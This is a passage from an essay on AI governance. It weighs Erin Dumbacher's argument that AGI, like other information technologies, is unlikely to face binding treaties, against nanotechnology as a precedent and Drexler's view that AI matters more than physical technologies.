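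In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article for Perry World House, Erin Dumbacher (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations rejects the nuclear comparison. She classes AGI as an information technology and compares it with the internet, radio and automation. Countries have managed these with technical standards and informal norms at best, whereas aircraft, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear fission all led to treaties. She concludes that binding controls on AGI are unlikely.

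Nanotechnology does not appear in her tables, and it would be hard to place because a nanofactory would make physical weapons from a digital file. Frontier AI also crosses her boundary, because it is software that depends on large buildings full of rare equipment. Her history is a good guide to how governments treat software once it has spread, but a weaker guide to whether they could limit the training of AI models.

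Some authors defend nanotechnology as a precedent, but they usually draw on a different part of its history. In 2023, two scholars of innovation argued in The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* that the field had useful lessons for AI. They mention grey goo, but give more weight to tangible problems such as health, the environment, regulation and public involvement. Their lessons come mainly from nanoscale materials and are much more relevant to AI products in everyday use than to a race for AGI. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* instead compares the promises made for the two technologies, recalling that President Bill Clinton spoke in January 2000 of molecular computers the size of a teardrop. This comparison is a reasonable warning about forecasts, but AI companies already have working systems and enormous sales, while nobody had a nanofactory to sell.

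Drexler now puts AI ahead of nanotechnology. He wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, on AI Prospects, that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", and that the prospects for advanced nanotechnology therefore matter less than they might seem.
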